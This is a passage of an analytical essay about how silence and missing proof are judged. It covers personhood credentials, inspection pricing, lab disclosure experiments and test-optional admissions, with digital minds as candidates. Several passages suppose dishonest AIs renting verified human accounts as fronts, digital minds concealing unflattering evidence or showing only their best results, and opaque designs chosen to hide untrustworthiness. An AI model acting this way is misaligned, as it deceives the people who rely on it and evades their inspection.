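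People have sold control of their verified accounts for small sums. *Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) examines Idena, a blockchain launched in 2019 that rewarded each verified human. Every one to three weeks, all participants had to solve six picture puzzles in the same two minutes, so that nobody could easily maintain many accounts. The puzzles kept bots out, but "puppeteers" began paying participants to solve them and hand over the keys to their accounts, although the reward for half an hour's work could be as low as $2 to $14. By May 2022, 23 entities controlled at least about 40% of the accounts.

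Idena's puppeteers wanted the network's own rewards, and a year of access to a company's payments would be worth far more to a dishonest AI. If 40% of credential holders were fronts for AIs with a quality near 0, the company would rate a credential holder at about 0.3. A limit of one credential per person, which Adler and colleagues consider essential, at least stops one willing person from fronting for thousands of AIs.

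The bookkeeper could also get the job and let an AI do it, with no rental needed. Adler and colleagues concede that a website may have difficulty detecting when a user hands an account to an AI after signing up, though it can look for signs such as activity at all hours. World now supports open delegation. *Sam Altman's human verification company is now building for AI agents* (Snow, 2026) describes a toolkit that lets verified humans lend their identity to AI agents.

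This gives the company a person to hold responsible, which is useful, but it does not excuse the agent for offering no proof. The human could not have proved her intentions, but perhaps the agent could have proved its own, and the company should judge it as it would any other digital mind that offers no proof.

### Losing without suspicion

Suppose that the credential works perfectly and the company rates every human at 0.5. Humans can still lose most of the jobs.

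Suppose one human competes for a job with n digital minds, each with a proven quality drawn evenly from 0 to 1. The human can't prove their quality, so the company rates them at the average, 0.5. It hires the candidate it rates highest, so it chooses the human only if every rival is below 0.5, which happens with probability (1/2)^n. With three rivals, the human's chance is 12.5%, compared with 25% if all four candidates could prove their quality or none could. With ten rivals, the human's chance is about 0.1%, compared with 9% if all were equally easy to assess.

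The best humans lose the most from being unable to prove their quality. A human with a quality of 0.9 would beat three rivals 73% of the time if she could prove it, but without proof she has the same 12.5% chance as every other human. The company loses much less, because the candidate it hires has an average quality of 0.77, which would rise only to 0.80 if the human could prove her quality too. So the company has little reason to spend much on better ways of assessing humans.

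Without rivals, the result depends on the standard the company sets. If it accepts any mind it rates at 0.6 or above, no human passes, although 40% of humans meet that standard. If the standard is 0.4, every human passes, including the 40% who fall short of it. The company has one estimate for all humans, so they all pass or all fail. In either case, it doesn't treat anyone's silence as evidence against them.

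In practice, the company would know something about a human applicant from references and perhaps an interview. Dennis Aigner and Glen Cain, in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets* (1977), considered an employer whose test is less reliable for one group of workers than for another. The employer's best estimate of a worker is a weighted average of the test result and the group's average, with more weight on the group's average when the test is less reliable. If the company gives the bookkeeper's references a weight of 20%, and they suggest a quality of 0.9, it will rate her at 0.58, which is still below the bar of 0.6.

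This employer underrates the good workers in the harder-to-assess group and overrates the bad ones, so it does not underrate the group on average. But Aigner and Cain also pointed out that an employer who dislikes risk will pay the group less, because the quality of each hire is less certain. A company choosing someone to run its payments has good reason to dislike risk, so it might prefer a digital mind with a proven quality of 0.5 to a human with an expected quality of 0.5.

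Cornell and Welch (1996), in *Culture, Information, and Screening Discrimination*, showed that even an employer with no such preference can favor the group it finds easier to judge. In their model, everyone knows the groups are equally good, but employers are better at judging applicants from their own background. When an employer hires the best prospect from a large pool, that prospect is likely to share the employer's background. An applicant has to stand out to be chosen from a large pool, and an employer is more likely to recognize someone as exceptional if it can judge them well.

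Proof could turn this against humans, even when the employer is human, by making digital minds easier to judge. If ten humans and ten digital minds apply, and the company rates every human at 0.5, it will prefer a human only about one time in a thousand. Adding more human applicants doesn't help, because the company rates them at 0.5 too. References good enough to spread the company's ratings of humans evenly from 0.25 to 0.75 raise a human's average chance against three rivals from 12.5% to 15.6%, which recovers only a quarter of what she lost by having no proof.

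Cornell and Welch predict that this kind of discrimination is most likely to arise and persist where quality matters but is hard to observe. Trustworthiness is a clear example. A human could compensate by working for less. If pay follows the company's ratings, a human rated at 0.5 can compete with a digital mind rated at 0.8 by asking for 0.3 less. She would keep her job, but an excellent human would earn the same as an average one.

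### When inspection has a price

The minds without proof discussed so far had no way to get it. Now suppose every mind can buy an inspection that reveals its quality. A mind that does not buy one has *chosen opacity*.

Let c be the price, and t the quality of a mind that is just indifferent between buying and staying opaque. As with any costly proof, that mind's quality minus the price equals the company's rating of uninspected minds:

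t − c = E[quality | no proof]

If quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, the minds below t have an average quality of t/2. The condition becomes t − c = t/2, so t = 2c. At a price of 0.1, minds below 0.2 stay opaque, and the company rates them at 0.1. Whitmeyer and Zhang use the same condition in *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure* (2022) and show that nobody buys if the price is at least 1 minus the average quality, which is 0.5 here.

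Many of the buyers would prefer that inspections did not exist. A mind with a quality of 0.4 pays 0.1 for an inspection and ends up with 0.3. If nobody could buy an inspection, the company would rate it at 0.5 and it would pay nothing. But when inspections are available, the company would rate it at 0.1 if it didn't buy one. Every mind with a quality between 0.2 and 0.6 buys an inspection and would be better off if none were available.

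Next, suppose that 20% of minds truly cannot buy an inspection, and the company cannot tell them from minds that refuse. The uninspected group now contains the 20% with an average quality of 0.5, plus those of the other 80% whose quality is below t:

t − 0.1 = (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × t²/2) ÷ (0.2 + 0.8t)

This simplifies to t² + 0.3t − 0.3 = 0, which gives a cutoff of about 0.42 and a rating of about 0.32. Of 1,000 minds, 200 cannot buy an inspection and another 334 choose not to. If the company could tell the two groups apart, it would rate the 200 at 0.5. Of the 334, 174 would then buy an inspection, and the company would rate the remaining 160 at 0.1.

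| Price of inspection | Minds that refuse, if all can buy | Rating of an opaque mind, if all can buy | Rating of an opaque mind, if 20% cannot buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | quality below 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| 0.10 | quality below 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| 0.25 | quality below 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| 0.40 | quality below 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| 0.50 | all | 0.50 | 0.50 |

One way to decide when a refusal stops being excusable is to ask whether a mind with nothing to hide would also have refused. If every mind can buy an inspection, even a perfect mind would refuse at a price of 0.5 or more, so a refusal carries no information. Below 0.5 the excellent minds begin to buy, but an average mind still refuses until the price drops to 0.25. Below that, every mind that refuses is worse than average. So 0.25 seems a reasonable price at which to start questioning refusals, though there is no single price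 at which the excuse fails. If a fifth of minds cannot buy an inspection at all, a refusal is never very damning, however low the price.

How much a company can infer from a refusal depends on the price of the inspection relative to what trust is worth to the mind. Suppose an inspection costs $5,000. If the difference between the worst and best possible ratings is worth $50,000 to the mind, the price is 0.1 on the scale of quality, and only the bottom fifth would refuse. If that difference is worth $10,000, the price is 0.5, and the company should infer nothing from a refusal. The same mind could therefore reasonably refuse an inspection for a small job but look suspicious if it refused one for a large job.

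All this assumes that minds know their own quality before they pay. A digital mind might not know how it would behave in a crisis until someone tested it. Whitmeyer and Zhang study senders who must pay to learn about themselves and then pay again to have the result certified. When learning is cheap but not free, the sender learns only whether its quality is above the cutoff. With a certification fee of 0.1, this is a pass-fail test with a pass mark of 0.2. The company would give every mind that passes a rating of 0.6, the average quality above 0.2. It would learn little about these minds, but the test would be bad for humans. If three digital rivals took it, a human rated at 0.5 would rank first only if all three failed, which happens 0.8% of the time.

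Making certification free would not fix this. If learning still has a cost, a mind in this model learns nothing about itself and gets a certificate confirming that, so the company rates it at the average. Whitmeyer and Zhang conclude that the receiver, here the company, is better off when certification has a modest fee, because a mind then pays for a certificate only when it has good news to report. In their example with an even spread, if complete self-knowledge costs about 0.03, minds investigate themselves only when the fee is between 0.1 and 0.4.

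### Architectures that resist inspection

A developer may have a choice between an AI design that others can inspect and an opaque one, which might be faster or cheaper. The advantage it gives up by choosing the inspectable design is then the price of inspection in the table. If developers already know how trustworthy their AIs are and the advantage is worth 0.1, only those whose AI has a trustworthiness below 0.2 choose the opaque design, and customers should rate an opaque AI at 0.1. If the advantage is worth 0.5 or more, every developer chooses the opaque design, and customers learn nothing from the choice.

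The inference is much weaker if the developer chose the design before it knew how trustworthy the AI would be. Whitmeyer and Zhang analyze a related case in which the receiver can see how much the sender investigates itself. The sender then investigates nothing, and the receiver rates it as average because it can see that the sender has no bad results to hide. A developer that publicly commits to an uninspectable design at the start of a project is in a similar position. Customers should be more suspicious if the developer reveals the design only after it has finished testing the AI.

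Whitmeyer and Zhang find that the receiver is worse off when it can see the sender's investigation, because the sender is then content with an average rating and nobody learns anything. Customers might therefore want a policy of marking down AIs with opaque designs, even when the design isn't evidence of bad intentions. This could push developers toward inspectable designs and give them a reason to make their AIs trustworthy, since customers could see the difference. But the lower rating would be meant to change developers' behavior, so a company that adopts the policy shouldn't treat that rating as an estimate of how far it can trust a particular AI.

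The AI did not choose its design. Customers have just as much reason to distrust it if the developer picked that design to hide something, but the AI's lack of choice may matter a good deal to whether the penalty is fair. The argument from incentives gives no reason to apply the same penalty to humans, at least while they have no choice about how easy they are to inspect, because the penalty could not make them any easier to inspect.

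### When human minds can be inspected

Humans may eventually be able to choose whether to prove their intentions. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that biotechnology might open human motivations to inspection. If it does, the bookkeeper will no longer be able to say that she has no way to prove hers. A personhood credential would still show that she is human, but not that she is unable to offer proof.

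As more people gained access to brain scans, the rating of someone who could not get one would fall gradually at first, then faster. Suppose a scan reveals a person's quality and costs 0.1, and the company can't tell who has access. If half of all humans do, the company rates an unscanned human at 0.42. The rating is 0.32 at 80% access, 0.20 at 95%, and 0.10 when everyone has access. A person who still cannot get a scan, perhaps for medical reasons, is therefore worst off when scans are almost universal, and would need a new kind of credential to show that the reason is genuine.

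Most people who agreed to a scan of their intentions would probably give up privacy as well as money. The scan might also reveal their illnesses, affections and opinions of their employer. Bostrom and Shulman describe a way to limit this loss of privacy for digital minds. The inspector would itself be a digital mind with full access, which would report on a single question and then discard its memories of everything else. Its source code could be public, so that both sides could check how it works. If this worked for humans, it would protect the privacy of people who agreed to a scan. It would also weaken the position of people who refused, because they could no longer cite privacy as their reason.

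A human might also become inspectable by becoming a brain emulation. How much she would give up depends on the philosophical question of whether she would survive the process. Bostrom and Shulman hold that a person can survive as an emulation, much as someone survives a coma. A bookkeeper who agrees might consider emulation an inconvenience, while one who thinks it would kill her and leave a copy would refuse at any salary. The company would therefore learn about her view of personal identity from her decision, but almost nothing about whether she would steal.

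Inspection could also lead to pressure to change. Bostrom and Shulman expect technology that allows fairly fine control of human motivation, and they worry that employers, governments or families will press people to modify themselves. A person whose scan showed a weakness for gambling might be able to pay to have it removed and then pass. Refusing a scan would then sometimes mean refusing to become someone else, which seems a much better excuse than wanting to hide a bad result. They suggest stronger standards of informed consent and limits on some kinds of modification. (Legal bans on demanding an inspection are another possibility.)

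Some people would refuse a scan on principle, whatever the price. In the model, the company cannot tell them from people who cannot get a scan. If they make up 20% of humans and are as trustworthy as everyone else, and a scan costs 0.1, the company rates every unscanned human at 0.32. They might do better if they could prove their principle, for example by belonging to a religious community that has always forbidden scans. The company could then judge them at the community's average. But once the company judged the community separately, it would rate the least trustworthy outsiders at 0.1, and they could raise their rating to nearly 0.5 by joining. The excuse would work only if membership cost them more than this gain of nearly 0.4.

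## Laboratory experiments on how people treat silence

The models assume that the company draws the right inference from silence. Economists have tested this assumption in laboratories and found that people, on average, adjust their judgments in the right direction but by too little.

### Guessing a hidden number

Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, tested a very simple form of unraveling with 324 participants at Harvard Business School. In each of 45 rounds, a computer drew a whole number from 1 to 5, all equally likely, and showed it to the sender. The sender could report the number truthfully or say nothing, and the receiver then guessed it. The receiver earned 110 − 20 × d^1.4 points, where d was the distance between the guess and the number, so an error of one lost 20 points and an error of two lost about 53. The sender's points followed the same formula,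 with d as the distance between the guess and 5, so the sender always wanted a high guess.

Every sender had proof, and every receiver knew it. In theory, senders should therefore report every number from 2 upward, and receivers should guess 1 when they see no report.

| | Fixed roles, no feedback | Changing roles, feedback after each round |
|---|---|---|
| Senders who reported a 1 | 11% | 11% |
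| Senders who reported a 2 | 42% | 50% |
| Senders who reported a 3 | 82% | 85% |
| Senders who reported a 4 | 94% | 96% |
| Senders who reported a 5 | 97% | 95% |
| Average guess after silence | 2.24 | 1.90 |
| True average after silence | 1.73 | 1.68 |

Senders with numbers above 2 disclosed them, as predicted, but the pattern broke down at 2. Receivers without feedback guessed 2.24 on average after silence, so a sender with a 2 gained slightly by hiding it.

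Suppose the bookkeeper joined this game with a quality of 3, the average, and no way to report it. Receivers without feedback would rate her at 2.24, a silence penalty of 0.76. The penalty would be 1.27 if they guessed the true average quality of silent senders, and 2 if unraveling were complete. The guesses resemble those of a group in which 40% of receivers ignore silence and guess 3, while the rest guess the silent senders' true average. In a version with ten numbers instead of five, the equivalent share was 28%.

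Jin and colleagues also asked participants what they thought others had done. Receivers knew that hardly anyone reports a 1, but those without feedback thought only 27% of senders reported a 2, when 42% did, so they overestimated how common 2s were among the silent senders. Senders predicted the receivers' guesses almost perfectly. Many participants who played both roles reasoned well as senders but naively as receivers, perhaps because a receiver has to reason about reports that nobody made.

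When the researchers multiplied the payoffs by ten, receivers' guesses were still about as far from the best guess as before. So a company might not interpret silence more accurately just because the job was important.

### What experience changes

Feedback made participants' guesses more accurate, but statistics about senders' reports did not. Some participants learned the true number after every round, and by the last 15 rounds their average guess after silence was 1.50, against a true average of 1.46. Over the same rounds, participants with fixed roles and no feedback guessed 2.18 on average, against a true average of 1.59. After round 45, Jin and colleagues showed some participants how often senders had reported each number, which was enough information to calculate the average hidden number, but these participants' guesses did not fall.

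A company that hires silent applicants also gets feedback, but it may be slow, since a dishonest bookkeeper might not steal until her third year. Jin and colleagues expect naivety to last where people buy rarely, as with houses, or can't easily check what they bought, as with the cleanliness of a restaurant kitchen. Decisions to trust someone's intentions seem to be both rare and hard to check.

Participants who learned that they had guessed too high lowered their next guess after silence, but those who had guessed too low did not clearly raise theirs. This imbalance would probably be worse outside the laboratory, because a company that turns silent minds away gets no feedback on them.

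When a sender reported a 1, receivers guessed between 1.25 and 1.53 on average, depending on the group, even though they knew the number was 1 and lost money by guessing higher. Jin and colleagues suspect that receivers wanted to reward senders for admitting bad news. A mind that proved something unflattering about itself might benefit from the same generosity.

In *Hiding a Flaw?*, Farina and Leccese (2025) gave senders two numbers instead of one, to make it easier for receivers to infer what a sender's silence meant. If a sender reports a 4 and withholds the other number, the omission is easy to notice. A company would be in a similar position if a digital mind proved which code it runs but nothing about how it handles forged invoices. Senders expected receivers to become more suspicious, and they reported 33% of their 1s and 2s, up from 17% with a single number. But receivers didn't become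 more suspicious. With one number or two, they guessed close to 3 for whatever a sender left out, as if they could learn almost nothing from the omission.

### When the receiver wants good news

In these games, the receiver has no reason to care what the number is. The company may well care whether the bookkeeper is honest, because a manager who has worked with her for years would like to believe that she is.

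Hagenbach and Saucet (2022), in *Motivated Skepticism*, studied receivers with a stake in what the hidden number was. Their participants, mostly students in Berlin, first took an intelligence test of 15 puzzles. For some receivers, the hidden number was their own test rank in a group of five; for others, it was the rank of a randomly assigned number. Senders did not know what the number meant. They could disclose it exactly or give a range that contained it, such as "1 to 4".

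In an experiment by Hagenbach and Saucet, some senders earned more when the receiver guessed a rank closer to first. If such a sender said "1 to 4", a skeptical receiver would conclude that the rank was fourth. Each guess was scored from 0 to 1, with 1 being the most skeptical. The average score was 0.58 when the rank meant nothing and 0.47 when it was the receiver's own intelligence rank. Receivers were less skeptical when skepticism meant thinking badly of themselves, and the effect was stronger when the skeptical answer was fourth or fifth than when it was second or third.

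The researchers also reversed the senders' incentives, so that the skeptical reading was more flattering. With this change, the average score was 0.64 for a meaningless rank and 0.69 for an intelligence rank, a difference that could be due to chance. The wish for good news therefore clearly weakened skepticism, but there was no clear evidence that it could also strengthen it.

Some of the drop could be reasonable, since someone who found the test easy has grounds to doubt that they came fourth. Hagenbach and Saucet found that receivers with a higher opinion of their own performance were less skeptical of bad news. But the receivers were judging themselves, not the sender, so this does not by itself show that the manager would excuse the bookkeeper's silence. If the manager did, that would help people with friends in the company but not a stranger with an unfamiliar architecture.

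### Picking the best evidence

Digital minds may have plenty of evidence and show only the best of it. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) compared this kind of selection with silence. An urn was equally likely to be red or yellow. In the red urn, 45% of balls carried the letter A and 10% the letter D, and in the yellow urn those shares were reversed. The sender saw the urn's color and between one and 50 balls drawn from it, and could show the receiver at most one ball in some sessions and at most three in others. The receiver then stated the probability that the urn was red, and the sender earned more for a higher probability.

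If the sender has drawn only one ball and it is an A, the chance that the urn is red is 82%, and receivers' average guess was also 82%. If the sender has drawn 50 balls, even a yellow urn will produce at least one A more than 99% of the time. An A is then almost no evidence that the urn is red if every sender shows its best ball, so the guess should be close to 50%. Receivers guessed 64% on average. They understood that the sender had chosen the ball, but they did not lower their guesses enough. Across the experiment, they made between 64% and 80% of the correction that the senders' actual behavior warranted.

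Receivers were about equally bad at interpreting silence. When senders could show every ball they had drawn but showed none, receivers' guesses were 10 to 15 percentage points too high. With ten or 50 balls to choose from, senders were rarely silent because they almost always found something worth showing.

Naive receivers would therefore help the bookkeeper by judging her silence too kindly, but hurt her by being too impressed by a rival that showed the best of 50 test results. On the urn scale, such a rival might deserve a rating barely above 0.5 but receive 0.64, and so beat a human whom the company correctly rated at 0.5.

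Farina and colleagues identified a minority of senders who did not exploit the receivers. These senders, between 9% and 18% in the three treatments described in detail, avoided showing good balls when the urn was yellow, apparently because they did not want to mislead anyone. They earned less than the other senders. Some of them stayed silent when they held a misleadingly good result, so the presence of honest senders does not always make silence less suspicious.

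### Senders who may have nothing to show

In all of these experiments, the sender had evidence and the receiver knew it. Two older experiments come closer to the bookkeeper's situation. *Voluntary Disclosures When Seller Level of Information Is Unknown* (King and Wallin, 1991) and *Information management and valuation* (Dickhaut, Ledyard and colleagues, 2003) studied sellers who might or might not know the quality of their asset. Buyers bid for the asset at auction and could not be sure whether a silent seller was hiding something.

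Hagenbach and Saucet summarize the two experiments as showing that unraveling fails more when the seller is less likely to be informed. Farina and Leccese describe the results as broadly in line with theory, which gives some support to the model of hidden inability.

The auctions make it harder to tell what an individual receiver thinks of silence. Jin and colleagues point out that bidding introduces its own biases. The price also depends on the keenest buyers, who may be much more optimistic than a typical one. Auctions might still represent a labor market fairly well, since the bookkeeper needs only one optimistic employer.

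### What naive receivers do to the penalty

Return to the example in which quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and 90% of minds have proof. If every receiver judges silence correctly, a silent mind gets 0.24. Now suppose that half of receivers ignore silence and rate a silent mind at the overall average, 0.5, while the other half still judge it correctly. A mind with proof doesn't know which kind of receiver it will meet, so it compares its own quality with the average rating, v:

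v = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × E[quality | silence]

Minds that could prove a quality below v stay silent. Substituting the average quality of the silent group gives 27v² − 5v − 2 = 0, so v is about 0.38. The silence penalty falls from 0.26 to 0.12.

| Naive receivers | Average rating of a silent mind | Silence penalty | True average of silent minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| 25% | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
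| 50% | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| 75% | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| all | 0.50 | 0 | 0.30 |

Skeptical receivers also judge silent minds slightly less harshly. When half of receivers are naive, minds with a quality between 0.24 and 0.38 start hiding their proof, which raises the silent group's average quality to 0.26.

The naive receivers trust the silent group too much, rating it at 0.5 when it is worth 0.26. Of 1,000 minds, 442 are now silent, of which 100 have no proof and 342 are hiding their results. Compared with a world where every receiver judges silence correctly, the silent minds gain 53 points of trust in total. The minds hiding their results receive 39 of those points, nearly three times the 14 that go to minds like the bookkeeper, which have no proof.

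The cost is easier to see in the earlier example, where the company only wants to know whether a mind will keep the deal. With 90% of minds open to inspection, a skeptical company earned 720. A naive company would also hire every silent mind, including the bookkeeper and 200 untrustworthy minds, and would earn 600, no more than before proof existed.

### Receivers that reason better than people

If AIs take over the screening of applicants, much of this softening may not last. Hagenbach and Saucet found that receivers who did better on the intelligence test were more skeptical. Each additional puzzle solved went with a rise of about 0.02 in the skepticism score. An AI could also easily use the tallies that Jin and colleagues' participants failed to use, since working out the average hidden number from them takes only a few lines of arithmetic. And an AI that screened applicants for thousands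 of companies could pool their experience, which would give it feedback that no single company has.

Better reasoning should make receivers accurate, not as harsh as possible. A receiver who had learned about unraveling from textbooks might assume that silence always means the worst, forgetting that some minds have no proof. Suppose half of receivers make this mistake and rate every silent mind at 0, while the other half judge correctly. If 90% of minds hold proof, silent minds are worth 0.26 on average but receive an average rating of only 0.13. The bookkeeper would then lose 0.37, more than if every receiver reasoned well.

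As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have had a language model play the receiver in a disclosure game with checkable evidence. The nearest tests concern suspicion of what others say. *Four Bridges* (2026) describes a game in which one agent knows which room is deadly and can warn the others or deceive them. Even when the informed agent was honest, agents running on many models voiced doubt, including 84% of those running on Claude Opus 5. Of the agents that voiced doubt, 44% entered the deadly room, compared with 21% of the rest. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that some models are suspicious without being good at detecting when suspicion is warranted.

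Language models may reveal more than they should when they are the senders. In the hidden-role game in *Do LLMs Strategically Reveal, Conceal, and Infer Information?* (2025), all players but one know a secret word and try to expose the outsider without revealing it. The models that knew the word usually won less than 6% of games because their clues revealed too much. They could have won 23% by giving clues unrelated to the word. If digital minds were equally bad at hiding unflattering evidence, fewer of them could pass as minds that have no proof, and silence would be less suspicious.

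A model that screens applicants would also have to recognize a proof. Bottazzi and Park (2026) point out in *Security awareness in LLM agents* that such an agent can judge its surroundings only from the evidence in its input. Unless it can run the check itself, it may not be able to tell a valid proof from a false report that a proof is valid.

Schneier's *Human Trust of AI Agents* describes a paid experiment built on a guessing game in which thorough reasoning leads every player to choose zero. People chose lower numbers against language models than against other people, mainly because more of them chose zero. If senders also expect an AI to infer that silence hides bad news, they may disclose more to it, even before anyone knows how AI receivers behave. Farina and Leccese's senders disclosed more because they expected receivers to be skeptical, but the receivers were not.

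A small change to Jin and colleagues' game would show which mistake, if any, a language model makes. Suppose one sender in ten cannot report its number, and the model knows this but not whether it is facing one of them. If the other senders hide only their 1s, the right guess after silence is about 1.7. A model that ignored silence would guess 3, and one that followed the textbook in assuming that silence always means the lowest number would guess 1.

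## College applicants without test scores

US college admissions provide a large real-world example of hidden inability. Many colleges let applicants decide whether to submit a score from the SAT or the ACT, the two standard entrance exams. Some applicants have no score and others withhold a low one, but the college sees the same blank in both cases.

### When the test sites closed

Before 2020, most selective colleges required a test score. When Covid-19 closed test sites, more than 500 colleges made scores optional and pledged not to penalize applicants who sent none. Liu and Garg (2021), in *Test-optional Policies*, report that the closures canceled the registrations of over half the students who had signed up for the SAT in September 2020. So an applicant who said she had been unable to take the test was easy to believe.

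McManus, Howell and Hurwitz (2023), in *Strategic Disclosure of Test Scores*, note that colleges did not require proof of a missed test, and that most applicants still had a score from the SAT or ACT. They studied about 276,000 people who had SAT scores and applied to at least one of 50 selective colleges for entry in fall 2021. The College Board, which runs the SAT, supplied the scores that applicants had withheld. Applicants whose scores were near the bottom of the range for a college's students disclosed them less than half the time, while those at the 80th percentile or above did so about 90% of the time.

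The closures were worse in some areas than in others, so they can be used to test the model. In the hardest-hit areas, applicants with lowish scores (the second to fourth tenths of a college's range) were 8 to 10 percentage points less likely to disclose them than similar applicants in the least affected areas. This fits the model. If quality is spread evenly, a sender of quality 0.3 shows its proof when 90% of senders have proof, because the receiver rates silence at 0.24. It hides the proof when only half have it, because the receiver then rates silence at 0.41. A sender of quality 0.1 hides its proof in both cases, and the closures likewise made little difference to whether applicants in the lowest tenth disclosed their scores.

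It is harder to tell whether the colleges kept their pledge not to penalize applicants for withholding scores. Among applicants in the lowest quarter of scores, those who withheld were admitted at a noticeably higher rate than those who disclosed at 56% of the colleges. McManus and colleagues interpret this as evidence that colleges generally did not penalize withholding. But a college that treated withholding as a sign of a low score would produce the same pattern, since it would still prefer an applicant who withheld to one who disclosed a very low score.

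### What silence cost at Dartmouth

Sacerdote, Staiger and Tine (2025), in *How Test Optional Policies in College Admissions Disproportionately Harm High Achieving Applicants*, studied their employer, Dartmouth College. They compared people who applied in 2017 and 2018, when Dartmouth required test scores, with people who applied in 2021 and 2022, when it did not. The number of applicants rose from 42,000 to 57,000, and 46% of the later group asked the college not to use a score.

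Of those roughly 26,000 applicants, about 5,000 had sent Dartmouth their scores when they took the test and later decided not to use them. Admissions officers did not use these scores, but the researchers could see them afterward. The researchers gave each of the 5,000 a weight so that the mix of scores among all applicants matched the mix in the years when everyone had to report. This assumes that the mix of scores had not changed, and that the 5,000 resembled other applicants who withheld the same score and had the same background.

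The researchers called applicants less advantaged if they were the first in their family to attend college, came from a high school among the most disadvantaged fifth in the US, or lived in a neighborhood with below-median income. Among less advantaged applicants with SAT scores of 1420 or more (out of 1600), Dartmouth admitted 10.2% of those who reported their scores and 2.9% of those who did not. Those who reported tended to have higher scores, but the relative gap was similar among applicants who scored between 1450 and 1490, at 7.4% and 2.0%. Reporting made much less difference for advantaged applicants, probably because the college already knew their high schools and could judge them by their grades.

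Applicants who withheld high scores seem to have made a mistake. They could look up that only about a quarter of Dartmouth's students had scored below 1440, so a 1400 seemed too low to submit. They could not see that admissions officers read each score in context, and that a 1400 is impressive from a school where three-quarters of students score below 1200. When scores were compulsory, Dartmouth admitted 8.0% of less advantaged applicants with scores from 1400 to 1440, and 3.8% of other applicants in that range. Yet when scores were optional, the two groups reported such scores about equally often.

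All these applicants had scores, so the gap measures what applicants lost by withholding them, not what they would lose if they couldn't take the test. The gap also doesn't show that Dartmouth was suspicious of missing scores. An applicant who withholds a 1500 loses the chance to stand out even if the college assumes she is average. As with the bookkeeper, that loss is separate from the silence penalty, and the Dartmouth gap may include both. To separate them, researchers would need to know how the college treated similar applicants when it knew they could not have taken the test.

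Applicants who reported scores may also have differed in other ways from those who withheld them. The comparison does not adjust for grades or athletic recruitment, and recruited athletes made up 2% of applicants in the earlier years but 16% of enrolled students. If athletes were more likely to report scores, they would account for some of the gap.

Critics mostly question how widely the result applies. Econofact's *Did Dartmouth researchers find that a test optional policy reduced its admission* (2024) cites an American Educational Research Association finding that test-optional policies made enrollment at 100 private universities more diverse. It also cites Zachary Bleemer's work on a University of California program that brought in more disadvantaged students by admitting applicants with high grades despite low test scores. In *Test-Optional College Admissions*, Avery, Shi and Magouirk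 (2025) found that elite colleges enrolled more students with high grades and lower scores once tests became optional, particularly first-generation and lower-income students.

These findings are compatible with the Dartmouth result, because a policy can admit more disadvantaged students overall while harming those who withhold a good score. Sacerdote and colleagues suggest that lower-scoring disadvantaged applicants gained when high scorers withheld their scores. Applicants with no score may have gained too, because the high scorers strengthened the group that submitted none. If advice based on this study persuades high scorers to report, a missing score will become a worse sign for applicants who have none to send.

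### How a college fills in a missing score

A college comparing an applicant who sent a 1400 with one who sent nothing has to treat the missing score as if it were some number. Dessein, Frankel and Kartik call this imputation in *Test-Optional Admissions* (2025). In their model, every applicant has a score, and the college announces in advance how it will impute the ones it doesn't receive. Three rules for doing this seem natural, and they lead to very different behavior.

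| Score the college fills in | What applicants do |
|---|---|
| Average of similar applicants who stayed silent | Everyone submits |
| Average of similar applicants who submitted | Nobody submits |
| Average of all similar applicants | Those above the average submit |

The first rule is the ordinary rational inference, and it leads to unraveling. Under the second, the applicant with the lowest submitted score would do better to send nothing, because that score is always below the average of those submitted. This repeats until no one submits a score. The third rule, which Dessein and colleagues call "no adverse inference", uses everything else in the application but ignores the decision to withhold a score. It is one way to interpret Dartmouth's promise in 2020 to review applications "without second-guessing the omission or presence of a testing element."

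Under the third rule, an applicant with excellent grades has more to gain from withholding her score, because the college assumes she scored higher. Applicants seem to understand this. McManus and colleagues report that when applicants' scores were at the 25th percentile of a college's students, those with grades around B disclosed them about 75% of the time, and those with an A or A+ about 35%.

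Chen and Jin (2025), in *Voluntary Report of Standardized Test Scores*, found the same pattern in a laboratory game. Each player had a public record and a private score, both from 1 to 5, and a computer playing the college admitted the half with the highest estimated totals. Among players with a score of 3, 90% of those with the worst record reported their score, but only 21% of those with the best record did. When the computer assumed higher scores for players who reported none, these shares fell to 82% and 12%. Treating silence more generously therefore mainly attracts people who already look good on paper, some of whom have evidence they could give.

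A promise about how a missing score will be treated is also not enough to protect applicants without scores. Suppose scores range evenly from 0 to 100, the college would like to admit anyone above 40, and it promises to treat a blank as a 50. Everyone with a score up to 50 stays silent, so silent applicants average only 25, and the college would rather reject them all, even though 50 is above its cutoff. It can do so and still keep its promise if it also rejects anyone who submits a 50. Applicants with scores between 40 and 50 then lose places they would have won if scores had been compulsory. To prevent this, the college would have to make a promise about its decisions as well.

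### Why a college might prefer not to see scores

Dessein, Frankel and Kartik (2025), in *The Test-Optional Puzzle*, show that under fairly broad assumptions a college does at least as well by requiring scores as by making them optional, so it is puzzling that a college would give up this information. A college could require every score, ask each applicant whether she would have submitted hers under a test-optional policy, and ignore the score if she says no. Applicants would face the same incentives as under that policy, and the college would admit the same students. It could then make better decisions by using the extra scores wherever they were useful. A college that worries about bias in the test can also correct for it more precisely when it sees the scores.

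The argument assumes that the college can choose any admissions rule and that taking the test places no burden on applicants. When test sites are closed, applicants effectively can't take it. Dessein and colleagues consider the burden small in normal times, because the SAT takes about three hours and costs $60, and low-income students can get the fee waived. But *Dropping Standardized Testing for Admissions Trades Off Information and Access* (Garg, Li and Monachou, 2020) cites an estimate that for every ten poor students who score well enough for college, another five would do so but never take the SAT or ACT, so they can't apply to a college that requires scores.

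Social pressure is another possible reason. Suppose that scores again range from 0 to 100, and that the public wants the college to admit only applicants with scores above 40. The college wants to admit a certain group, such as talented fencers, whatever their scores. If everyone can see the scores, the public objects to each fencer below 40, and the objection grows with each point below that mark. Measured in points, the objection averages 8 across all fencers. If nobody can see the scores, the public correctly expects fencers to average 50 and has no objection. The college avoids criticism because nobody can identify the fencers who scored below 40.

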